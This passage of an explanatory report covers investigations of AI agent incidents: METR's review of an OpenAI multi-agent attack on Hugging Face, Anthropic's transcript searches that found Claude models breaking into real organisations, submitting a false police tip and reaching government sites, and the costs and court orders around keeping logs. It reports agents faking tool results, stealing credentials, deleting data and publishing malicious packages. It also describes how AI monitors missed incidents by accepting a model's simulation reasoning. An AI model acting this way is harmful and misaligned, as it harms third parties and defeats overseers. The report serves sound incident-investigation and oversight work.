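On August 3, the investigators proposed that OpenAI share a much broader set of data, but said they would publish without it if they could clearly describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying that collecting everything would take substantial additional time. In their second draft, on August 7, the investigators therefore warned that the transcripts probably covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack and might omit important events. On August 12, OpenAI sent back the results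 of its own test, which confirmed the shortfall, and offered a more complete set.

The investigators' only leverage was their freedom to describe the gap in public. That may have helped here, but a week earlier OpenAI had been ready to publish with a warning about the gap, and another company might have done no more than that.

Coverage rose from roughly 30% of the relevant activity to a bit over 90%, which changed some findings. Wijk and colleagues had taken "PHASEONE", a recurring word in the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They could now trace who wrote and read each message, which let them put the agents' joint projects in order. They redid all their graphs and most of their analysis.

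The investigators also didn't find the faked command results until their third visit. An earlier search for deception had missed them, so the extra days may have mattered as much as the extra transcripts. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after the planned two days, its own reassuring statement about tampering would have been the main public one.

### The missing model

Even with more time, the investigators could not have re-run parts of the attack with some of the evidence changed, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack.

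*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such re-runs, which Anthropic made after its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. In July, Anthropic had reported, based largely on the models' stated reasoning, that they appeared to attack real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. It then re-ran one model, Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. A second model had stopped its attack on its own, which looked reassuring in the transcript, but it continued in most re-runs.

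Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check the findings about the Hugging Face attack in this way. The finding about the agents' motives, for instance, rests on their reasoning traces. An experimenter could have tested it by removing the warning about forbidden methods from the instructions and counting how many agents still joined the attack.

Encrypting a model does not destroy it, so OpenAI could presumably let investigators run it later in an isolated environment. The terms of the August investigation did not include this, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine whether the agents would have gone further under different conditions.

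### What OpenAI removed from the report

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The company commented on several drafts and sent its last redactions on August 24, two days before METR and OpenAI published their reports.

Most of the redactions that Wijk and colleagues mention were to protect intellectual property. They include some details of how OpenAI trained and used the research model, exact figures for the length of the transcripts, and parts of the names that some agents gave themselves. OpenAI also limited the public report to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. The private version contained more than a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

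A paraphrase is accurate only if the investigator understood the original, and these agents often reasoned in fragments that were hard to follow. In one case, the investigators thought an agent wanted to intercept its own commands, but they warn that it may have meant the scoring system's commands. Another agent, which had just learned to fake commands, considered whether the trick could help it pass its task. That passage was not among the thirty, and the investigators were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it, so readers get neither the text nor a summary. If the raw text had been public, other researchers could have tried to interpret it themselves.

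Readers also cannot fully check some of the numbers. The calculation behind the 3–4% figure for loss from container resets itself gave 7.5%. The investigators believe this was too high, but OpenAI redacted the reasons for the correction.

OpenAI understandably would not want competitors to read how it trained an unreleased model. The limit on excerpts is harder to judge. Raw reasoning may reveal something about training, but Wijk and colleagues do not explain why thirty excerpts were acceptable and a hundred were not.

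### How to read a redaction statement

The report opens with a redaction summary statement, according to which OpenAI removed nothing "important to our conclusions" except where the text notes a redaction. The statement is useful because only someone who has seen the removed material can vouch for this. If OpenAI had cut a finding that contradicted the published conclusions, and the investigators and OpenAI could not agree on how to describe the cut, the investigators could have used the statement to alert readers.

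But the investigators decide what counts as important. METR describes this as a subjective judgement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out of an earlier pilot with AI companies. METR also acknowledges there that some interesting details supporting its key claims were removed without a note in the text or a qualification in the statement. The statement on the OpenAI report also does not cover evidence that OpenAI never handed over or questions that the agreement excluded. It does not cover the edits that the investigators made in response to OpenAI's feedback either, which affected the report's structure, emphasis and tone as well as its accuracy.

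Two of METR's later publications on Anthropic show that the absence of redactions reveals little about the depth of a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. However, they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

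Readers can check more of the first review, but it is based on much less evidence. With the second, they know roughly what they are missing but have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could also show other developers how to move faster, which would worsen the risks that METR is concerned about. The second argument is a serious one, because a safety report that helped everyone speed up would be partly self-defeating. But the company decides when that argument applies, and the same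 redactions also protect its business, so an outsider can't tell which reason was decisive for any particular passage.

### The dispute over independence

Some readers of the OpenAI report objected that three people with six days and a narrow list of questions could not adequately investigate an incident of this size. Others objected to calling the investigation independent. OpenAI had invited the investigators, set the dates, selected the data and held the right to redact, and it could decline to invite them again. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, experts have also questioned the independence of evaluators more broadly because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews.

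Wijk and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. METR had made a similar admission about its earlier pilot, in which it let companies withdraw silently partly to maintain such relationships.

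The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which passages it affected, or whether people who did not need to be invited back would have made a finding more prominent or worded it more harshly.

The investigators think the arrangement sets an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and twice let them return when the data proved inadequate. Its staff answered questions during an unusually busy period. The investigators mention no law that required OpenAI to do any of this, and if their report had punished the company for its openness, the next company might have withheld its transcripts.

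The report's content is also evidence against the harsher criticism. It differs from OpenAI's account of the agents' goals, documents faked entries in the transcripts, and shows that OpenAI's first selection left out most of the relevant activity. OpenAI could have tried to redact much of this as non-public information, but the report still includes it.

The objection about scope is stronger than the one about honesty. The report is good evidence of what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. It gives almost no assurance about how OpenAI trained them, how well the company contained them or how competently it responded, because the investigators had agreed not to examine those subjects. Citing the report as an independent investigation of the whole incident would be misleading, and the investigators do not present it as one.

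### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On September 9, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate four incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems without authorization. The terms were broader than OpenAI's. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks and said it intended to allow as much time as METR considers necessary, but any extension requires both sides to agree.

METR may also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for a wider pattern, which OpenAI's terms ruled out. The broad request helped before the investigation had properly begun, because Anthropic found the evidence for the fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The company also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis. One transcript reveals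 less than a thousand would, but it at least lets outsiders check Anthropic's interpretation against the source.

In its summary of the agreement, Anthropic does not mention redaction rights or say whether METR may run the models involved. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information that companies most want to protect can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

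Anthropic then announced more generous terms for METR's continuing work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), it said it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question these in public as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

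Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. The first two exclusions could seriously hinder the investigation of an incident. If an agent deletes part of an online shop's database, the transcript is customer data. If a developer's lawyers direct the internal inquiry, they may claim privilege over its results. The announcements do not specify whether the October terms also apply to METR's investigation of the four Claude incidents.

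Eight weeks from the September announcement would have ended on November 4, although Anthropic did not say when the period began. On November 5, METR published its assessment of research at Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this project was separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents. Searches had found no METR report on the four Claude incidents by late November 2026, so Anthropic's own account is the main source on them.

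## Anthropic's search of old transcripts and the cost of keeping and reading logs

Anthropic found the four Claude incidents that METR agreed to investigate by going back through old transcripts it had kept. A retrospective review is a search of old logs for events that nobody noticed when they happened. It requires a custodian who still has the logs and is willing to pay for the reading. Anthropic searched three times in 2026, and what it found depended heavily on which transcripts each search covered.

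### Three break-ins in 141,006 runs

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests. On July 24 it identified three break-ins. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, contained an attack on a real organization.

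All six runs used tests from Irregular, an outside company that builds them for AI developers. Each test gave Claude a fictional scenario with a flag to capture, much as in ExploitGym. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it within about an hour. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to get into the company's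 database. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the system as real.

The earliest of these attacks happened in April, so the evidence had gone unread for about three months. Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. The models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and a login with a guessed password can look much like any other login in the victim's records. Anthropic's transcripts were much clearer evidence, but nobody outside Anthropic and its partner knew there was anything to ask for.

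Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could both have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The network logs would have been the easier place to start. Any connection from a supposedly sealed-off machine to a public address is a fault, whatever the agent was trying to do, and a simple program can check for these every night. Someone has to read a transcript to find out why Claude made the connection, but that can wait until they know which transcript to open.

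Anthropic also did not learn everything from the right transcript when it first found it. The July report describes Opus 4.7 extracting data from the company it attacked. In September, after a longer analysis, Anthropic added that the model had also deleted a user's account in one of the four runs.

### The run that the first search missed

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that also had internet access but were left out of the July search. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a fourth break-in.

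Anthropic attributes the omission to its search method. It had many transcripts and wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents look for the relevant material themselves. An agentic search can be faster than having a program apply the same test to every file, and it can find things no one thought to write a rule for, but its coverage is harder to establish afterwards. The July report gave an exact total, and readers could not tell that some of the relevant runs were missing from it.

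OpenAI had made much the same mistake when it first selected transcripts for METR. In both cases, the reviewers may have read the transcripts competently. The error came earlier, in choosing which transcripts to review, and people noticed it only when they had to assemble the collection again.

A much simpler check could also have flagged the log of the January run. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an IP address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognized that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times. It then looked for other routes, reached the internet, and got into a third party's machine. A password in a file there gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one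 person's personal information before its token budget ran out.

An agent that tries to stop eight times and can't is a sign of a broken test. Counting failed abort commands takes almost no effort, and it would have given somebody a reason to open this transcript in January instead of about seven months later.

Reading a small part of every transcript would have been less useful. The seven runs behind the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the harm could come very late. In the Opus 4.7 transcript that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about the first 1,800 of more than 2,000 actions attacking its assigned target, so a reviewer who sampled only the opening hours would have found nothing wrong.

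### A filter for 481 million transcripts

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. They also included logs from reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards) and logs of subagents (agents that other agents start).

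Anthropic first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, about 1.9% of the total. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This search was far more thorough than the July one, and the result is reassuring because it suggests there were no other large break-ins from Anthropic's test environments. It is less informative about the 472 million transcripts that stopped at the first stage, which looked for signs of internet access. An agent can reach the internet through a script that assembles the address from pieces, or through a background program that prints nothing, so the transcript may not contain an address to find. The first stage could also easily miss damage an agent does without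 leaving the company's network, such as deleting a colleague's files.

Finding the four known incidents again is only a weak test of the filter, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A better test would be to read a random sample of the transcripts that the filter rejected, but even a large sample can miss very rare incidents. If reviewers read 10,000 rejected transcripts and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 contained one. Across 472 million transcripts, that still allows for about 140,000 incidents. If only ten bad transcripts were left, reviewers would have to read about 120 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

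A sample of 100 messages was enough for METR's work on the Hugging Face attack because METR was estimating what share of the activity it had, and that share was large. A company that wants to know whether an archive contains any break-in can't rely on sampling. It needs a filter it has good reason to trust, and preferably more than one, based on different signs of a break-in.

A search of Anthropic's records is also limited to runs whose transcripts reached Anthropic and still exist. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported a separate incident from its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic left this incident out of the September assessment and planned to assess those transcripts later.

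### A false police tip and a Medicare portal

Anthropic's statement covered only incidents of "similar or worse severity", and a month later the company disclosed some lesser ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers all of this much less severe than the break-ins and says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

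Among them was a false tip about a homicide. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page did not describe any suspect. Based on the transcript, Anthropic says Claude seemed to be making up example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, though this view may change with further analysis.

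The police say Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the company told the police in the week of October 9. The police called the delay unacceptable. They had a copy of the tip, but their system had marked it as spam and never passed it on to investigators. This kept them from acting on it, but it also meant that nobody there asked where it came from.

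The tip was more than seven weeks old when Anthropic published the results of its search. The 481 million transcripts may not have included it, or Anthropic may have judged it too minor to report. It would have been easy to overlook. Claude's instructions told it not to log in or share personal information, but they did not forbid submitting forms, so a reviewer looking for broken rules might have found none. A search for hacking would also have found nothing, since the form was open to the public. But the police took it seriously that an AI system had presented itself as a witness. The number of incidents a review finds depends partly on whose definition of an incident the reviewer uses.

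Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models.

OpenAI also reviewed the logs of millions of past runs, and one of its cases had a similar delay. On June 18, its AI accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the access.

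These dates do not establish how OpenAI learned of the access, so the case is harder to interpret. If the review of past runs uncovered it, retrospective review worked, though slowly. If an alert or a complaint from outside came first, the case shows only that old logs help confirm what somebody already suspects. Discovery was also only part of the delay. After learning of the access, OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. In July, Anthropic had taken three days to begin notifying the victims in its own case.

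### What it costs to keep the text and to read it

By a rough calculation, storing the 1,300 or so transcripts METR studied would cost about $7 a year, although companies often give cost as a reason for deleting logs. OpenAI redacted the transcripts' exact lengths, but if they averaged 5 million tokens each, they would total 6.5 billion tokens. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so the transcripts would fill 26 gigabytes without compression. At 2.3 US cents per gigabyte per month, a typical list price for standard cloud storage, that comes to about 60 cents a month.

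OpenAI could store the text for more than 50,000 years for roughly $400,000, the value of the computing credits METR used. Even if the transcripts took up a hundred times as much space as assumed, a year's storage would cost about $700, less than 0.2% of the credits' value.

The comparison slightly overstates the cost of reading, because the credits also paid for METR's experiments and its work on the message board. The $400,000 is also based on OpenAI's own prices, and is probably more than the computing cost the company. But it leaves out the time of the three investigators and the OpenAI staff who collected the data. Under the same assumptions, the $400,000 comes to about $62 per million tokens of transcript. Much of that must have paid for rereading, because each of the investigators' twelve searches went through the full set again.

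Paying people to read the transcripts would not have been feasible. Those 6.5 billion tokens are nearly 5 billion words, which would take one person about 160 working years to read once at 250 words a minute.

The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic used a filter. Suppose that its 481 million transcripts averaged 100,000 tokens each. The text would fill about 190 terabytes and cost about $4,400 a month to store, a trivial amount for a company of its size. Having a model read everything once would cost about $48 million, even at a low price of $1 per million tokens. Reading only the 1.9% that the first stage escalated would cost less than $1 million. The average length and the price are guesses, but the filter cut the reading by a factor of about 52 whatever their true values. In exchange, the company accepted the risk of missing something.

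Storage costs are a poor reason to delete plain-text logs after 30 days. The risks to privacy and security are better reasons.

### Machines, network traffic and saved models

Transcript text is cheap to store because it holds only what passed through the model, but other kinds of evidence take up much more space. The table applies the same storage price to the roughly 1,300 agents in METR's set, using illustrative sizes.

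| Record | Assumed size | Storage cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Text of 1,300 transcripts | 26 gigabytes | $0.60 |
| One snapshot of each agent's machine, at 50 gigabytes | 65 terabytes | About $1,500 |
| One day of full network traffic, at an average of 10 megabits per second per agent | 140 terabytes | About $3,200 |
| One saved model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | About $46 |

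A snapshot copies a machine's whole disk, including the operating system and every installed package, even though the agent may have changed only a few files. One snapshot is rarely enough, because nobody knows in advance which step will cause harm. Full snapshots every hour for three days would bring the monthly bill in this example to more than $100,000. Software that stores only the changes since the last snapshot can greatly reduce that bill, but an agent that builds and deletes large programs all day produces many changes to store.

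A full network capture contains every package, web page and file that the agent downloaded. Most of this traffic is encrypted, so the capture is of little use unless somebody also kept the keys. A plain list of connections takes a tiny fraction of the space and would have been enough to show that Irregular's supposedly sealed machines were reaching the internet.

Storing one model costs little, but storing many and keeping them usable is expensive. A developer may save a model at many points during training, and an incident can involve any of these versions, as the January break-in did. To question or re-run an old version, the developer needs specialized chips and software that still works with it. The developer also has to guard each saved model against theft for as long as it is stored, because a thief could run it without any safeguards.

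Anthropic's investigation did not have the surrounding machines, so for re-runs of more than one step, it had another Claude model make up the results of the tool calls. Anthropic acknowledges that these simulated results could not perfectly reproduce the original environment and may have led to unrepresentative behaviour. Snapshots of the test machines would have helped reproduce part of that environment, but not the real websites that the models attacked, which belonged to other people and have since changed.

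### How AI readers go wrong

People cannot read these archives, so they give most of the work to AI, which makes different mistakes from a tired human reviewer. Wijk and colleagues give several examples from their work at OpenAI. One of their analysis agents left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified tool results found one that seemed to predate the message board. The investigators now believe that finding was an error.

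A careful person can catch these errors by going back to the data. It is harder to correct for an analysis model that adopts the point of view of the agent whose transcript it is reading, as Wijk and colleagues found GPT-5.6 Sol often did. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as a harmless diagnostic. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

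The investigators also could not rule out that Sol misled them on purpose. Since it had taken part in the attack, they thought that reading about agents working together against the rules might make it more likely to do the same. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The volume of material limited how much Wijk and colleagues could check. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always mention the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say that they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI. Both statements seem right, so an AI reading of a very large log is better treated as a list of leads than as a finding.

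Anthropic has a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact. Claude Opus 4.8 looks for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, and a second filter checks what it flags. When Anthropic ran this monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

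Hiding the reasoning from an AI monitor can also make it miss incidents. The monitor caught the incident in the internal research model's transcript only because the reasoning identified the harm the model was causing. When given only the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because it is hard to tell from them that the model did any harm. A reviewer who wants to catch both kinds of case has to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and pay for both runs.

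The amount of context a reader sees also affects its judgement. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time and asked whether each came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the same model had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1% of its steps. A reader that goes through a long transcript in order may be drawn into the agent's interpretation in the same way, and may judge more soberly if it sees short passages out of order. But it could then miss wrongdoing that spans several steps, because each passage can look innocent on its own.

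Anthropic also used AI graders for much of its September analysis and could not check all of their output by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons than in totals because, in any such review, a grader that is too strict will probably be too strict about both halves of an experiment, so the difference between them will still be informative. A count of incidents in an archive has no comparison group, so grader errors directly affect the total.

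### What customers pay to keep

A developer that searches its own archive has the advantage of owning the computers. A deployer usually buys logging from a vendor, so the vendor's prices strongly influence how long the deployer keeps its logs.

In 2025, LangSmith, a commercial service that records the runs of AI agents for the companies that build them, deleted ordinary records after 14 days and kept others for 400 days at a higher price. Langfuse, a competitor, gave customers access to the last 30 days of data on its free plan and the last 90 days on its cheapest paid plan. Under LangSmith's 14-day limit, the online shop would probably have lost the record of its agent's run before it noticed the missing addresses.

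Disk space accounts for little of these prices. The services also index the logs so that customers can search them quickly, which takes more computing than storage does, and longer retention is an obvious feature to reserve for customers who will pay more. But customers have to choose a plan before anything has gone wrong. Someone testing a new agent on a small budget will pick the cheap plan, and that agent may well be the one most likely to cause an accident.

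A 2023 breach of US government email shows the risk of making a useful log an optional extra. Hackers based in China had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that give access to email accounts. They read mail at about two dozen organizations, including the State Department and the Commerce Department. The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the breach in June 2023, using an optional type of log entry that records when somebody opens items in a mailbox. Its staff had written a rule that raised an alarm if an unfamiliar program did so.

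Microsoft included those entries only in its more expensive licences. The State Department had paid for them, but many other customers had not, so they could not have found the intruders in the same way. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that studied major breaches, criticized this arrangement in its 2024 report on the case and argued that cloud companies should provide such logs at no extra charge.

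By then Microsoft had already agreed to give customers on standard licences the detailed email logs and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. It announced the change in July 2023, a week after the breach became public and following talks with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It also raised the default retention period for those customers from 90 to 180 days. The change took months to reach everyone, and federal agencies on the cheaper licences were still getting access in February 2024. For customers with premium licences, Microsoft stored email logs for a year by default.

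## The court order that made OpenAI keep deleted conversations

A lawsuit can override the retention periods that companies set for themselves. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company believed those conversations might contain evidence. The records in dispute are chats rather than agent logs, but the US rules on lost evidence apply to any electronically stored information that matters to a case, including agent transcripts. The order also covered OpenAI's API, which many companies use to run agents, so OpenAI probably also had to keep some agents' prompts and tool results.

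### Legal holds and Rule 37(e)

In US federal courts, a company has to start keeping relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. It must then suspend any routine deletion that would destroy them, which lawyers call a legal hold. The duty falls on both sides, so if the online shop were thinking of suing the developer of its coding agent, it would have to save its own transcripts too. A company outside the dispute, such as the package registry, usually has no such duty until it receives a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence.

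Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers what happens when a party loses electronic evidence. The court must first find that the party should have kept the information for a current or expected lawsuit, that it lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps, and that nobody can restore or replace it. If the developer lost its copy of the shop's tool calls, the court might not be able to make the last finding, because the engineer's laptop has the same calls. Losing a reasoning trace would be more serious, since there may be no other copy.

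If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. It might let the jury hear about the loss, or stop the party that lost the records from relying on related evidence. The harshest penalties are available only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of the information, and even gross carelessness is not enough. If the court finds such intent, it may presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against that party.

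Routine deletion before any dispute is therefore usually lawful. Suppose a developer deletes all its logs after 30 days, when no lawsuit is expected and no other law requires it to keep them. If the shop complains on day 35, the court has no grounds to punish the developer. In a 2005 case about the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, the US Supreme Court said such deletion policies are common in business and that companies create them partly to keep information from others, including the government.

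This gives a company that expects its logs to be used against it a reason to choose a short retention period before anyone complains, and a reason not to search old logs. When Anthropic found three break-ins in its old test transcripts, it learned that the victims might have claims against it. A company that never looked could have let the same transcripts expire without expecting a lawsuit. Logs do help companies fix faults and can clear them of blame, but these reasons for keeping logs are weakest for the records of a company's worst mistakes.

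### How the order came about

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers later brought similar cases. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of copying their articles to train its models and of reproducing that content in ChatGPT's answers. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, they wanted the answers so that experts could study how ChatGPT used news content and how often it attributed false statements to the newspapers.

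The two sides disagree about who was slow to act. The publishers say the Times reminded OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve its models' outputs (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In a formal objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) says it told the Times the next month that it could not reasonably keep all conversations indefinitely, and that the Times did not object for ten months.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but she asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. The publishers asked again in May, saying that OpenAI was deleting a significant volume of conversations. OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep them voluntarily. On May 13, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy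 law required it.

Three days later, in a second *Order*, Wang (2025) declined to reconsider. She repeated her January example of a user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. If many users did this, the surviving chats would understate the copying.

OpenAI replied that the publishers had no evidence of anyone covering their tracks this way. It already kept tens of billions of conversations, which it considered more than enough for a representative sample. It also argued that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data would be irrelevant to their claims, and that full compliance would take months of engineering. District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, upheld the order on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered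 it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

OpenAI was right that the publishers were speculating, but a larger sample does not fix the problem Wang described. If users deleted 10% of all chats but half of the infringing ones, the infringement rate among the remaining chats would be only about 56% of the true rate, no matter how many the experts read. Wang ordered a test to see whether the deleted chats differed from the rest, but the result is blacked out in the publishers' public filing. The bias could easily be worse with agent logs, because an employee whose agent has damaged a database has an obvious reason to delete the transcript.

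### What OpenAI had to keep

The order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and to the API, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI says it stored the data in a separate secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

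Wang kept the rest of the API under the order, although OpenAI had a good argument for exempting it too. API customers could not choose which logs to delete, because all of them expired after 30 days. A user trying to hide something could not have skewed the remaining logs, so Wang's main reason for the order did not apply.

At the hearing on May 27, Wang tried to calm users' fears by repeating that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data ended on September 26, 2025, after a little over four months. The two sides had agreed to end it, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) made their agreement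 official in October.

OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving the outputs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains the publishers had listed, many of which had names like those of news sites. The agreement sets no date for deleting the stored data. So someone in Ohio who deleted a chat in June 2025, expecting it to be gone within 30 days, can't know when OpenAI will delete it.

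### The sample of 20 million conversations

OpenAI had to keep the records, but the publishers still had to negotiate for access. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI offered 20 million. They accepted the smaller sample as a first step, but OpenAI then proposed to run the search on its own and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

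Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), one reason was that chats unrelated to the publishers could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. She thought users' privacy was sufficiently protected because the sample was a tiny fraction of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order already restricted how the parties could use the evidence.

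OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale could not be proportionate to the needs of the case. Stein disagreed and upheld Wang's decision on January 5, 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's proposal would have kept opposing lawyers from reading millions of people's chats. But the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search, and whoever holds the records can select them poorly by accident, as OpenAI did when it first searched for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

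According to the publishers, OpenAI handed over the sample in December with more than 19 billion redactions, made with an AI tool. Wang, who put the sample at about 15.4 million logs, calculated that this was over a thousand redactions per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22. The episode suggests that agent logs would be hard to share safely. Names and addresses appear throughout such logs, and a tool strict enough to catch them all may also remove the file names and commands that an investigator needs.

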